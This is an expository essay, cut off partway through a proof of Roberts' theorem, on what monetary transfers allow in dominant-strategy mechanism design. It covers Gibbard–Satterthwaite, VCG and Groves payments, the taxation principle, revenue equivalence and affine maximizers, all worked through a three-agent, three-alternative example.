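# What monetary transfers can and cannot achieve in dominant-strategy implementation with multi-dimensional types and finitely many alternatives

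## Social choice without money and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to set the rules of a collective decision when participants have private information and act in their own interest. Suppose a city planner must choose between an opera house, a school and a park. Residents know what each project would be worth to them, but the planner does not, and a resident who expects their report to affect the decision has a reason to misreport. The planner can, however, charge or pay residents amounts that depend on what they report. Which ways of turning people's values into a decision can the planner then use so that nobody ever gains by misreporting, whatever the others report?

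Without money, almost no worthwhile rule makes truth-telling a dominant strategy. With money, the planner can always choose the project with the greatest total value by using the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. But Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if residents can have any values for the projects, the planner can do little except maximise some weighted version of that total. The planner's other options therefore depend heavily on how varied the possible values are.

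### The model

A group of finitely many agents must choose exactly one alternative from a finite set A. Agent i's type, or valuation, is a list v_i that gives the amount of money v_i(a) each alternative a is worth to the agent. Mishra and Sen (2018), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, write a profile of types (one type for each agent) as a matrix with a row for each agent and a column for each alternative. The running example has three agents and three alternatives.

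| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 11 | 18 | 17 |

Types like these are multi-dimensional because no single number can describe what agent 2 thinks of all three alternatives. In an auction of one painting, by contrast, a bidder's type is usually a single number, the painting's value to that bidder.

The remaining definitions follow Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*. An agent's domain is the set of types it might have, as far as the planner knows. If the alternatives are all gifts, the domain might contain only lists of non-negative numbers; if any list of real numbers is possible, the domain is unrestricted. A social choice function, or rule, f picks one alternative for every profile of reported types. In the example, the rule "pick the alternative with the greatest total"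 returns b, and the rule "pick agent 1's favourite" returns a.

A payment p_i is the amount that agent i pays, which is negative if the agent receives money. An agent has quasi-linear utility if its utility is the value of the chosen alternative minus the payment. For example, if agent 2 values alternative c at 8 and pays 3, its utility is 8 − 3 = 5. A strategy is dominant if it serves an agent at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other agents do. In a majority vote between two alternatives, voting for the one you prefer is dominant because your vote either leaves the result unchanged or changes it in your favor.

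### The theorem

Suppose the planner uses the greatest-total rule and no money changes hands. On the true values, b wins with 18 against 17 for c, and agent 2 gets 7. If agent 2 instead reports 10 for c, then c wins with 19 and agent 2 gets 8. Agents 1 and 3 can also gain by exaggerating when the others are honest. If agent 3 reports 11 for c, then c wins and agent 3 gets 9 instead of 5. If agent 1 reports 20 for a, then a wins and agent 1 gets 10 instead of 6. All three have a reason to exaggerate because they pay nothing for doing so.

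Asking voters only for rankings, rather than numerical values, does not remove the incentive to misreport. A voter who ranks a first, b second and c third, and who knows that a has no chance, may do better by putting b on top. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, named after Gibbard (1973), *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1974), *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, shows that redesigning the ballot does not solve this problem. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments*, state it as follows. Suppose that agents may hold any ranking of the alternatives, that the rule selects a single alternative for every profile without using chance, and that at least three alternatives are each chosen at some profile. Then the planner can implement the rule in dominant strategies if and only if it is dictatorial.

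An agent is a dictator if, whatever the others report, the rule picks that agent's favourite among the alternatives the rule can return. The rule "pick agent 1's favourite" makes agent 1 a dictator. Such a rule gives nobody a reason to lie, since agent 1 gets what it asks for and the others have no influence.

The harder half of the theorem is that no other rule is truthful. Nisan derives it from Arrow's theorem, which concerns methods for merging individual rankings into one group ranking. Arrow proved that, with three or more alternatives, such a method must always follow one person's ranking if it respects unanimous agreement and if the group's order of any two alternatives depends only on how individuals order those two. Suppose f is a truthful rule. If a change in one agent's ranking moves the choice from a to b, that agent must have ranked a above b before the change and b above a after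 it, since otherwise the agent could gain by lying. Nisan uses f to build a group ranking. The group's order of a and b is found by moving both to the top of everyone's ranking, keeping each person's order between the two, and placing whichever one f returns above the other. The fact about single changes guarantees that f returns one of the two, that the comparisons never form a cycle, and that the group ranking has Arrow's properties. It then follows from Arrow's theorem that one agent is a dictator.

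The theorem applies only to deterministic rules with at least three possible outcomes. With two alternatives, majority voting is truthful and has no dictator. With three alternatives a, b and c, a rule that ignores c and takes a majority vote between a and b is also truthful, so the theorem's condition concerns the number of alternatives the rule can select, not the number available. Randomization allows a few more truthful rules, such as drawing an agent at random and choosing that agent's favourite. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) shows that randomization adds little else, because every truthful scheme is a lottery over schemes in which either only one agent affects the result or only two alternatives are possible.

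Theorists have found it most rewarding to relax the assumption that any ranking of the alternatives is possible. Suppose the alternatives lie along a line, like the possible levels of a tax, and each agent has an ideal point and likes alternatives less the further they are from it in either direction. If the mechanism chooses the median of the reported ideal points, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. This result is due to Hervé Moulin, and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) includes it in a survey of the field.

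Letting agents report numbers instead of rankings does not avoid the impossibility, because Gibbard's 1973 proof covers every "game form", meaning any set of messages for each agent together with a rule that turns messages into an outcome. The greatest-total rule in the running example has no dictator and can return all three alternatives, so without payments it must give some agent a reason to lie at some profile.

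### What money changes

When the planner can charge and pay agents, an outcome for an agent consists of an alternative and a payment. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to these outcomes because it assumes that an agent might rank them in any order, and the planner can rule out some rankings in advance. For example, no agent prefers getting b and paying 5 to getting b and paying nothing.

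That argument is correct, but a theorem's conclusion can still hold when its hypothesis fails, and a close relative of this theorem survives substantial restrictions on preferences. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, extended the impossibility to economies in which people exchange goods and everyone prefers more of each good to less. So the fact that people like money cannot fully explain how transfers avoid the impossibility. The extension depends on a property of preference domains that they call richness, which the domain of quasi-linear preferences lacks.

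Roughly, a domain is rich if it meets the following condition for any two of its preferences and any two outcomes x and y. If x's ranking relative to y does not worsen from the first preference to the second, the domain must contain a third preference under which x is still at least as good as every outcome it matched or beat under the first, and y is still at least as good as every outcome it matched or beat under the second. Laffont and Maskin use a diagram of indifference curves to show that quasi-linear preferences fail this condition.

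Suppose c is worth 1 more than b to one person and 3 more than b to another. Both would rather have b for free (outcome x) than c at a price of 5 (outcome y), so the proviso holds. The first person is indifferent between b for free and c at a price of 1, so the blended preference must not rank c at 1 above b for free. It can therefore value c at most 1 more than b. The second person is indifferent between c at 5 and b at 2, so the blended preference must not rank b at 2 above c at 5. It must therefore value c at least 3 more than b, which contradicts the first requirement.

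Escaping dictatorship through transfers depends on quasi-linear utility, under which the extra amount an agent would pay to have c instead of b does not depend on the price of b. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) shows that dictatorship returns when agents' utilities may depart even slightly from the quasi-linear form in certain ways.

### Implementable rules and the taxation principle

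A mechanism, in its simplest version, consists of a rule f and a payment p_i for each agent, both of which depend on the reported types. Write v_−i for the reports of everyone except agent i. The mechanism is truthful if

v_i(f(v_i, v_−i)) − p_i(v_i, v_−i) ≥ v_i(f(v_i′, v_−i)) − p_i(v_i′, v_−i)

for every agent i, every true type v_i, every other type v_i′ that the agent might report, and every v_−i. On the left is the agent's utility from an honest report, and on the right its utility from reporting v_i′, with the true values v_i measuring the result in both cases. A rule f is implementable in dominant strategies if some payments make this inequality hold throughout. The inequality is weak, so a lie may do as well as the truth but never better.

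Not every payment rule makes honest reporting optimal. Charging each agent the value it reports for the winning alternative, for example, replaces the reason to overstate with a reason to understate. Under the greatest-total rule, an honest agent 2 would get b, pay 7 and gain nothing. If agent 2 reported (0, 1, 0) instead, b would still win, with 12 against 11 for a and 9 for c, and agent 2 would pay 1 and gain 6.

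The flaw is that the price of b to agent 2 depended on agent 2's own report. By the taxation principle, a mechanism is truthful exactly when, for any reports of the others, each agent faces a list of prices, one for each alternative, that does not depend on its own report, and the chosen alternative maximizes the agent's value minus price among the alternatives it could bring about by some report. Ma and colleagues use an equivalent convention, giving the unreachable alternatives an infinite price.

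Nisan gives the short proof in full. With the others' reports fixed, if two reports by agent i led to the same alternative b at different payments, an agent whose honest report led to the higher payment would send the other report instead. So each reachable alternative has a single price. Each type must also get its favourite reachable alternative at those prices, since otherwise an agent of that type would send a report that leads to it. Conversely, when both conditions hold, a report only selects an item from a fixed menu, and the honest report already selects the best one.

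In the running example, suppose agents 1 and 3 have reported their true values, and agent 2 faces prices of 0 for a, 0 for b and 2 for c. Agent 2's net values are 0, 7 and 6, so it prefers b. The lie that worked before, reporting 10 for c, would still bring about c, but agent 2 would pay 2 and be left with 6 instead of 7.

It is easy to find a menu that gives one agent a reason to report truthfully, but hard to find menus for all agents at once, because the group gets only one alternative and it has to be every agent's favourite at their own prices. If every price were zero, agent 1 would want a while agents 2 and 3 wanted c, so no choice could satisfy the condition. The prices must lead all three agents to the same alternative at every possible profile, and the VCG mechanism provides such prices when the rule is to maximise total value.

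A fixed-price dictatorship, as Ma and colleagues call it, also meets this condition, though trivially. Agent 1 chooses at prices that never change, say 5 for a and nothing for b or c. Agent 1 then takes b, which gives a utility of 6, compared with 5 from a. The other two agents' reports change nothing, so each faces a menu with only one item, which must be their favourite.

The principle goes back at least to Peter Hammond's work of 1979, and its name to Roger Guesnerie in 1981, according to *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024). Novikov points to a parallel line in Soviet control theory, where Vladimir Burkov and Enaleev proved an equivalent statement in 1985 as part of what their school called the fair play principle. Much of the later literature states the principle for auctions, but it holds for every domain, as *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016)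 notes, and the proof above used no feature of the alternatives or the values.

### Why it is enough to consider direct reports

So far every agent has reported a complete type. Real procedures often work differently. For example, prices may rise round by round until bidders drop out, or voters may distribute points. By the revelation principle, no such procedure can implement a rule that cannot be implemented by asking agents directly for their types. Hammond (1989), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, describes the principle as the more or less independent discovery of several authors in the 1970s.

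Suppose some procedure gives every agent a dominant strategy, and these strategies lead to the alternative that f picks. The planner can then ask agents for their types and carry out, on each agent's behalf, the strategy that suits the reported type, with the same payments as before. If an agent of type v_i could gain by reporting v_i′, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as an agent of type v_i′ would, which contradicts the assumption that its original strategy was dominant. Any rule that can be implemented in dominant strategies can therefore be implemented by a truthful direct mechanism, so a proof that no such mechanism exists for f also rules out every other procedure.

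The revelation principle carries over one equilibrium of the original procedure but does not rule out others in the direct mechanism. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin warned that the new mechanism may have untruthful equilibria with unwelcome outcomes. The problem is serious when agents must guess how the others will behave. For that setting, Whitmeyer (2026) proved in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* that the principle holds across all environments only if the planner assumes that agents will play the planner's preferred equilibrium. Whitmeyer also showed that if agents' types are independent and payoffs are quasi-linear, a planner with unrestricted transfers can use a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful to come as close as desired to the payoff of any mechanism's equilibrium.

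The worry is much smaller with dominant strategies, since an agent need not form beliefs about the others. The remaining worry is that ties may make an untruthful report dominant too. Laffont and Maskin give conditions on preferences and on the rule under which no untruthful report is dominant.

Despite the principle, indirect procedures can be useful in practice. Reporting a number for every alternative can be a heavy burden on agents when the alternatives are, say, all the ways of dividing a hundred items among bidders, and Nisan notes that a procedure with several rounds can reduce that burden considerably.

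## The case that transfers remove the impossibility

Between 1961 and 1973, three economists working on separate problems found prices that lead every agent to prefer the alternative with the greatest total value. Their method works for any number of alternatives and any set of possible types, including the unrestricted domain, where the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only dictatorship if there are no transfers.

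### The Groves payment

Agent i wants an alternative with a high v_i(a), while the planner wants one with a high total value. The difference is the value to the other agents, so the planner can align agent i's interests with its own by paying agent i that amount, as measured by the others' reports. In the running example the rule picks b, so agent 1 would receive 7 + 5 = 12, agent 2 would receive 6 + 5 = 11, and agent 3 would receive 6 + 7 = 13. Including their own value for b, each would end up with 18, compared with 11 if the group moved to a or 17 if it moved to c.

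These payments would cost the planner 36 to secure a decision worth 18. But the planner may also charge agent i a sum h_i(v_−i) that depends only on the others' reports. Agent i cannot influence that sum, so it has no bearing on which report is best. The two parts together make up the Groves payment:

p_i(v) = h_i(v_−i) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(f(v)).

To prove that honesty is dominant, let v_i be agent i's true values and v_j the values reported by each other agent j, honestly or not.

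1. If the rule chooses a, agent i's utility is v_i(a) + Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a) − h_i(v_−i).
2. Agent i's report can change only a, so agent i wants the a that maximises v_i(a) + Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a).
3. If agent i reports v_i, the rule chooses exactly that a, so no other report does better.

The argument requires a largest total to exist, and one always does when there are finitely many alternatives. It works for any set of possible types, since shrinking the set only removes possible lies. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1998) point out in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* that it also works however many numbers a type contains and however likely each type is. But it does require each agent's values to depend only on that agent's own information.

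The planner still has to pick h_i. The usual choice, from Clarke's *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971), is the highest total value that the other agents could have reached without agent i. Agent i then pays the loss that its presence causes the others, and the result is the VCG mechanism. In the running example, agents 2 and 3 together value c at 17 and b at 12, so agent 1 pays 5. Agents 2 and 3 pay nothing because b already gives the other two agents their highest total in each case, 11 for agents 1 and 3 and 13 for agents 1 and 2.

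The same calculation gives a price for every alternative. Each cell below shows the price, followed by the agent's value minus that price.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 16 (−6) | 5 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Agent 2 | 0 (0) | 0 (7) | 2 (6) |
| Agent 3 | 3 (−2) | 0 (5) | 5 (4) |

All three agents like b best at their own prices. This is because each agent's net values are the group totals of 11, 18 and 17 minus a constant, which is 17 for agent 1, 11 for agent 2 and 13 for agent 3. Every agent therefore ranks the alternatives as the planner does.

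The lies that helped agents without transfers now leave them worse off. Agent 2 faces the same prices as in the earlier example, so it loses by exaggerating its value for c. If agent 3 reports 11 for c, it pays 5 and ends up with a net payoff of 4 instead of 5. Agent 1 could still get a chosen by reporting, say, 20 for it, but it would pay 16 for an alternative it values at 10.

Dominance guarantees only that no agent can gain by lying alone. Suppose agents 2 and 3 agree that each will report 20 for c. Then c wins with 40, and neither pays anything, because the other's exaggerated report is enough for c to win. Agent 2 gets 8 instead of 7 and agent 3 gets 9 instead of 5, while agent 1 gets nothing. The three-line proof is still correct, since it holds the other agents' reports fixed, but a planner who expects such deals cannot rely on it.

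### Markets, public goods and firms

William Vickrey, the earliest of the three economists, studied markets with few traders. Abba Lerner had suggested that a state agency could correct such markets by "counterspeculation" but had not explained how. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey worked out what the agency would have to do. If it set a single price based on what traders reported, sellers would understate their supply to push the price up. Vickrey's agency instead collects everyone's supply and demand curves, finds the quantities at which they balance, and pays a seller for its rth unit the price that would have balanced the market had that seller supplied only r units.

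A seller's report then determines how much it sells but not the price it gets for any particular unit. A seller who understates supply loses profitable sales, and one who overstates it must deliver units at a loss. Vickrey doubted that the state could ever justify the expense of carrying out the scheme in full. He also noticed a mild form of the collusion problem. Traders who can predict the final price fairly closely may all distort the parts of their curves well away from it, which costs them nothing and improves the terms others get.

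Vickrey was more hopeful about selling a single object. He proposed that the highest bidder should win and pay the second-highest bid. With bids of 10, 8 and 5, the winner pays 8, which is what the second bidder loses by not getting the object, so this is the VCG mechanism again. Vickrey contrasted it with the Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it. A bidder in the Dutch auction must guess what rivals will do, whereas a bidder in the second-price auction needs no information about them. If N bidders in a Dutch auction draw their values independently and uniformly from the same range starting at zero, the equilibrium is for each to bid (N − 1)/N of their value, which is half with one rival and nine tenths with nine.

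Clarke addressed how to pay for public goods, such as street lighting, which everyone enjoys whether or not they contribute. People asked to pay in proportion to their stated benefit will understate it. Under Clarke's scheme, a court or some other body first assigns each person a share of the cost that does not depend on what they will report. Each person then pays a fixed charge, which depends on their assigned share and the others' stated demands, and a variable charge for changing the outcome from what it would have been if their own demand had matched their assigned share. The fixed charge corresponds to h_i, because people cannot change their own fixed charge by changing their report.

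Suppose, in the running example, that every alternative costs 6 to carry out and each agent's assigned share is 2. Clarke's scheme charges agent 1 its share plus the 5 from before, and the other two only their shares, so the payments are 7, 2 and 2. Clarke showed that contributions always cover the cost and generally exceed it.

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considered a firm whose head allocates resources among largely independent units based on their managers' reports. A manager who cares only about their own unit's profit may gain by sending false information. Groves's solution lets each manager keep that profit and adds a payment equal to the profit the head expects the other units to make, given all the reports, minus a constant. The head can calculate this payment from the reports alone, even if the head cannot check them. A profit-sharing plan would also align the managers'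 interests, but the head would need to know the firm's actual profit.

Groves proved that accurate reports and the right decisions then form a Nash equilibrium, so each manager does best by reporting accurately and deciding correctly if the others do the same. For a choice among finitely many alternatives, the three-line proof gives the stronger result that honesty is best whether or not the others are honest.

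*Incentive-based Decentralization* describes the principle common to these schemes as charging each individual "the cost to all others of his choice", or paying them the benefit to others.

### Weights and fixed numbers

The planner need not weigh everyone equally. Suppose the rule picks the alternative with the highest score, where the score of a is Σ_j w_j v_j(a) + k(a), the weights w_j are positive and each k(a) is a fixed number. Such a rule is an affine maximizer, and the following payments implement it:

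p_i(v) = h_i(v_−i) − (1/w_i) [Σ_{j≠i} w_j v_j(f(v)) + k(f(v))].

If the rule chooses a, agent i's utility is the score of a divided by w_i, minus h_i(v_−i). Agent i therefore wants the rule to choose the alternative with the highest score, and an honest report ensures that it does. Dividing by w_i requires a positive weight, so agents with zero weight need separate treatment.

With weights of 3, 1 and 1 in the running example, the scores are 31 for a, 30 for b and 17 for c. Alternative a wins, although it has the lowest unweighted total. Agents 2 and 3 together score 17 from c but only 1 from a, so agent 1 causes them a loss of 16 and pays 16/3, the loss divided by agent 1's weight. That leaves agent 1 with about 4.67. Bringing about b would have cost 5/3 and left about 4.33, so agent 1 gains nothing by lying. Agents 2 and 3 pay nothing, but influencing the choice now costs them more. Agent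 2, for example, could have had b for nothing under equal weights but would now have to pay 8.

A weight thus acts as an exchange rate between one agent's money and another's. In the two-bidder auctions of identical items in Dobzinski and Nisan (2018), *Multi-Unit Auctions*, one bidder pays w times the loss it causes the other, and the other pays the loss it causes divided by w. A planner might use weights to favour poorer residents, or those who live closest to the site. Only the ratios matter, because multiplying all the weights and all the fixed numbers by the same positive amount leaves every choice and payment unchanged.

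The fixed number k(a) works like the report of one more participant whose values everybody knows. The planner can use it to represent a cost, for example by setting k(b) = −2 if b costs 2 to carry out and the other alternatives cost nothing. With equal weights, the scores then become 11, 16 and 17, so c wins. With Clarke's choice of h_i, the agents pay 0, 2 and 3.

Another use is to set a reserve price. A seller who would rather keep a painting than sell it for less than 9 can treat "no sale" as an alternative with a fixed number of 9. Bids of 10, 8 and 5 then lead to a sale at 9 instead of 8. If the fixed number were 12, the seller would keep the painting.

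Finally, the planner may want to exclude an alternative. A large negative k(a) does this if there is a limit to how much agents could value a, but on the unrestricted domain agents can report values high enough to outweigh any finite k(a). Dobzinski and Nisan's definition avoids this problem by letting the planner name a set of allowed alternatives in advance and maximise only over those. The proof does not change, because agents want the highest score among the allowed alternatives and still get it by reporting honestly. If the planner rules out b in the running example, c beats a by 17 to 11, and agents 2 and 3 pay 2 each.

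### Why the payments are nearly unique

Once the planner has chosen a rule, it has little freedom over payments. In the running example, with the reports of agents 1 and 3 held fixed, those two agents together value b at 11 and c at 9. The greatest-total rule therefore switches from b to c when agent 2's value for c exceeds its value for b by 2, so agent 2 must pay exactly 2 more for c than for b. If the difference in price were only 1, an agent 2 who valued b at 7 and c at 8.5 would exaggerate its value for c to get c. If it were 3, an agent 2 who valued b at 7 and c at 9.5 would understate its value for c to get b.

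The general argument is similar. Let π_a and π_b be an agent's prices for a and b, given the others' reports. Every type for which the rule picks a must weakly prefer a to b at these prices, so π_a − π_b ≤ v(a) − v(b). Every type for which the rule picks b must weakly prefer b to a, so π_a − π_b ≥ v(a) − v(b). If there are types of both kinds arbitrarily close to one another, the upper and lower bounds coincide and the price gap has only one possible value.

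Such neighbouring types exist if the domain is connected (roughly, all of one piece). Any split of the alternatives into two groups also splits the agent's types into two sets, according to which group the rule picks from, and connectedness means these sets must touch. Where they touch, the price gap between some alternative in one group and some alternative in the other is fixed. Chains of fixed gaps therefore link every alternative to every other. If some alternatives could not be reached from a given one, splitting the reachable ones from the rest would produce another fixed gap, making one more alternative reachable. So every gap is fixed, and the planner can only raise or lower the whole price list by an amount that depends on the others' reports.

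*Characterization of Revenue Equivalence* (Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues, 2007) proves this for every implementable rule when there are finitely many alternatives, each agent's domain is connected and values change continuously with the type. It traces the result to Green and Laffont (1977) and Holmström (1979), who dealt only with rules that maximise total value. Holmström also assumed a smooth path between any two types. For example, agent 1's prices for a, b and c are −1, −12 and −17 in the subsidy scheme that cost the planner 36, and 16, 5 and 0 in the VCG mechanism, a difference of 17 for each alternative.

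If the domain is not connected, the rule may not determine the price gap. Suppose the planner knows that agent 2's values are either (0, 7, 8) or (0, 7, 12). The rule picks b for the first type and c for the second, and neither type gains by misreporting at any price gap from 1 to 5. A seller could then charge 5 more for c than for b, whereas a connected domain would have allowed only 2.

Connectedness is sufficient but not necessary for payments to be unique up to adding the same constant to every price. Heydenreich and colleagues give an example with one agent and three possible types, whose values for a, b and c are (2, 4, 3), (1, 4, 1) and (2, 5, 3), and a rule that picks a, b and c for them respectively. If a is free, b must cost exactly 3 and c exactly 1. They also give an exact test that applies to any domain. For each pair of alternatives, it finds the most by which each one's price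 can exceed the other's, including limits that arise indirectly through other alternatives. Payments are unique in this sense exactly when the two amounts sum to zero for every pair and for all reports by the other agents.

On the unrestricted domain, Groves payments are the only ones that implement the greatest-total rule. A planner who wants different payments can change h_i, but any other change requires a different rule.

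### Rules outside the family

The strongest argument for transfers is that they let a planner maximise total value, or any positively weighted sum of values with a fixed adjustment for each alternative, however many alternatives there are and whatever agents might value. The planner can set the prices without knowing how types are distributed. The proof is short, but it does not rule out implementing other rules.

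Suppose a planner wants to choose the alternative whose lowest value to any agent is highest. In the running example this is b, which gives everyone at least 5, while a and c each give somebody nothing. Groves's method works because a weighted total is the sum of agent i's own value, suitably scaled, and a term that the planner can calculate from the others' reports and pay to i. The lowest value in the group does not split up in this way, so the method does not help here. Other payments might still work, but the three-line proof does not settle whether they do.

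Rules outside the family exist in at least some settings. Laffont and Maskin studied how to choose the level of a single public good from a continuum, when agents' values rise smoothly to a peak and then fall. They found that, with two agents, payments can implement a rule that sets the level at which the cube of one agent's marginal value (the gain from slightly more of the good) and the other agent's marginal value add up to zero. This rule does not maximise any weighted sum of the two agents' values. They also showed that no payments can implement the rule that maximises a weighted sum of the logarithms of the agents' values. However, their agents' values come from a narrow class, and the range of implementable rules shrinks sharply when agents may attach any values to three or more alternatives.

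## The case that transfers allow only weighted sums of values: Roberts' theorem

If agents may attach any values to the alternatives, no payments can implement the rule that picks the alternative whose lowest value to any agent is highest. Suppose there are two agents, and agent 2 values a at 3, b at 1 and c at 0. If agent 1 is of a first type, with values 10, 12 and 0, the lowest values are 3, 1 and 0, so the rule picks a. If agent 1 is of a second type, with values 0.5, 2 and 0, the lowest values are 0.5, 1 and 0, so the rule picks b. The first type will accept a only if b costs at least 2 more than a, and the second will accept b only if b costs at most 1.5 more than a. By the taxation principle, both types face the same prices, so at least one of them will lie.

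The rule fails because it responds to the overall level of agent 1's values, while the agent's choice at given prices depends only on the differences between them. Roberts (1979), in *The Characterization of Implementable Choice Rules*, proved that every truthful rule on the unrestricted domain is an affine maximizer.

### The theorem

The theorem has four hypotheses, which Mishra and Sen set out in much the same form:

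1. There are finitely many alternatives, at least three, and the rule picks each of them at some profile.
2. Every agent's domain is unrestricted.
3. The rule is deterministic.
4. Agents have quasi-linear utility, and the rule is implementable.

The conclusion is that there are non-negative weights w_1, …, w_n, not all zero, and a fixed number k(a) for each alternative, such that at every profile the rule picks an alternative with the highest score

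Σ_i w_i v_i(a) + k(a).

Roberts did not assume that the planner cares about total value, that the rule treats agents alike, or that small changes in the reports have small effects. He also put no limit on payments to or from the agents. If the planner excludes some alternatives in advance, the theorem still applies to the rest, provided at least three remain.

With three agents and three alternatives, four numbers therefore determine the whole rule except at ties. Two are weights, since the third follows from the weights summing to one. The other two are the differences between the fixed numbers, because only those differences matter. Roberts' theorem is a strong restriction because a rule could in principle depend on the nine reported values in any way.

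The theorem closely resembles the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

| | Gibbard–Satterthwaite | Roberts |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | None | Any |
| Possible types | Every ranking of the alternatives | Every list of real numbers |
| Alternatives the rule can return | At least three | At least three |
| Use of chance | None | None |
| Rules that remain | One agent's favourite | The highest weighted sum plus fixed numbers |

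Dictatorship appears in both columns. Nath's *Game Theory and Algorithmic Mechanism Design* lists it as the affine maximizer in which one agent has weight 1, all others have weight 0, and every fixed number is zero. If the fixed numbers differ, the result is a fixed-price dictatorship. For example, the dictator who paid 5 for a and nothing for b or c corresponds to k(a) = −5.

One can even recover the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Roberts' by setting all payments to zero. A rule that is truthful without payments is implementable, so it must be an affine maximizer. Take an agent i with a positive weight. Its price for a must exceed its price for b by exactly

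(1/w_i) [Σ_{j≠i} w_j (v_j(b) − v_j(a)) + k(b) − k(a)].

If agent i never pays anything, this amount must be zero whatever the others report. This requires every other weight to be zero and all the fixed numbers to be equal, so agent i is a dictator. The argument also applies to rules that use only rankings, because the planner can turn any list of values into a ranking by breaking ties alphabetically.

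On the unrestricted domain, money thus adds only the ability to spread the weight over several agents and to favour some alternatives by fixed amounts.

### From truthful reporting to positive association of differences

Roberts' proof starts from a property he called positive association of differences (PAD). Suppose a rule picks a at some profile, and every agent's value for a then rises by more, or falls by less, than its values for the other alternatives do. The rule satisfies PAD if it still picks a after every such change.

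To see why every implementable rule satisfies PAD, fix the reports of everyone except agent i. Suppose the rule picks a when agent i's type is v_i and b when it is v_i′. The bounds that make payments nearly unique then apply to the agent's prices for a and b:

v_i′(a) − v_i′(b) ≤ π_a − π_b ≤ v_i(a) − v_i(b).

Comparing the two ends removes the prices:

v_i′(b) − v_i′(a) ≥ v_i(b) − v_i(a).

So a change in one agent's type can move the choice from a to b only if that agent's value for b relative to a does not fall, a condition that economists call weak monotonicity. Now suppose a is chosen at the old types, and every agent's value for a rises by more than its value for any other alternative. Each agent's value for every other alternative then falls relative to a. If the agents switch to their new types one at a time, no switch can move the choice away from a, so PAD holds.

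The rest of the proof combines PAD with the large domain and the presence of a third alternative, and makes no further use of payments.

### How the weights emerge

Dobzinski and Nisan (2009), in *A Modular Approach to Roberts' Theorem*, called Roberts' proof somewhat "magical" and offered a more modular one, hoping it would help extend the theorem to problems such as combinatorial auctions. Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan (2009), in *Two Simplified Proofs for Roberts' Theorem*, gave a proof that keeps Roberts' central idea but simplifies the construction around it. Ma and colleagues later adapted the steps of this proof to a wider class of utilities. The account below follows Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan's proof except in the final steps, from a common set to the weights, which follow Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky (2012), in *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains*.

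The lead of a over b at a profile is the list of differences v_i(a) − v_i(b), one for each agent. In the running example, agents 1, 2 and 3 value a at 10, 0 and 1 and b at 6, 7 and 5, so b's lead over a is (−4, 7, 4). One lead is larger than another if its entry is larger for every agent.

PAD implies that if the rule picks a at some profile, it cannot pick b at any profile where a's lead over b is larger for every agent. For instance, an implementable rule that picks b in the running example cannot pick a at a profile where b's lead over a is (−3, 8, 5), though it may pick c.

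Suppose, for contradiction, that the rule picks a at profile v′ and b at profile v, even though a's lead over b is larger at v. Construct a third profile in which a's lead over b is halfway between the two, and every other alternative is worth far less to everyone than a or b. Compared with v′, a has gained on every other alternative, so by PAD the rule picks a. Compared with v, b has gained on every other alternative, so by PAD the rule also picks b, which is a contradiction. The argument depends on the unrestricted domain, which guarantees that the third profile is possible.

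Let P(a, b) be the set of a's leads over b across all profiles at which the rule picks a. Under the greatest-total rule, P(a, b) contains every lead whose entries have a positive sum and none whose entries have a negative sum. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, the plain sum is replaced by three times the first entry plus the other two. For b's lead over a in the running example, this weighted sum is 3 × (−4) + 7 + 4 = −1, which is why a beat b under those weights. The aim is to show that for any implementable rule some set of weights divides the possible leads in this way, and that the same weights work for every pair of alternatives.

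The sets P(a, b) have three properties.

Each set P(a, b) is closed upward, meaning that if it contains a lead, it contains every larger one. If the rule picks a at a profile with a given lead over b, we can raise everyone's value for a and keep all other values fixed. By PAD the rule still picks a, now with a larger lead.

P(a, b) and P(b, a) are complementary, in that for every lead α of a over b, either α is in P(a, b) or −α is in P(b, a), and both can hold only if α is on the boundary. To show that at least one holds, we start from a profile at which the rule picks a and construct a second profile at which a's lead over b is α and its lead over every other alternative c is larger than it was at the first. The rule cannot pick any such c at the second profile, so it picks either a, which puts α in P(a, b), or b, which puts −α in P(b, a). Both cannot hold away from the boundary, because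 if the rule picks a at a lead slightly smaller than α, it cannot pick b at α.

Finally, if α lies in P(a, b) and β lies in P(b, c), and neither is on the boundary, then α + β lies in P(a, c). At some profile, a leads b by α, b leads c by β, and a is far enough ahead of any remaining alternatives to exclude them. The rule cannot pick b there, because at some other profile it picks a with a smaller lead over b. It cannot pick c either, because at some other profile it picks b with a smaller lead over c. So it picks a, whose lead over c is α + β.

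This is the first step that requires a third alternative. With only two alternatives, the rule "pick a only if every agent prefers it" has the other two properties and is implementable, but no weighted sum of values describes it.

To find the fixed numbers, let γ(a, b) be the smallest uniform lead that a needs over b, meaning the point at which leads (q, q, …, q) begin to belong to P(a, b). It is finite because the rule picks each of a and b at some profile. For example, if there are three agents and the rule maximises the unweighted total minus a cost of 2 for b, then γ(b, a) is 2/3, because three leads of 2/3 add up to 2.

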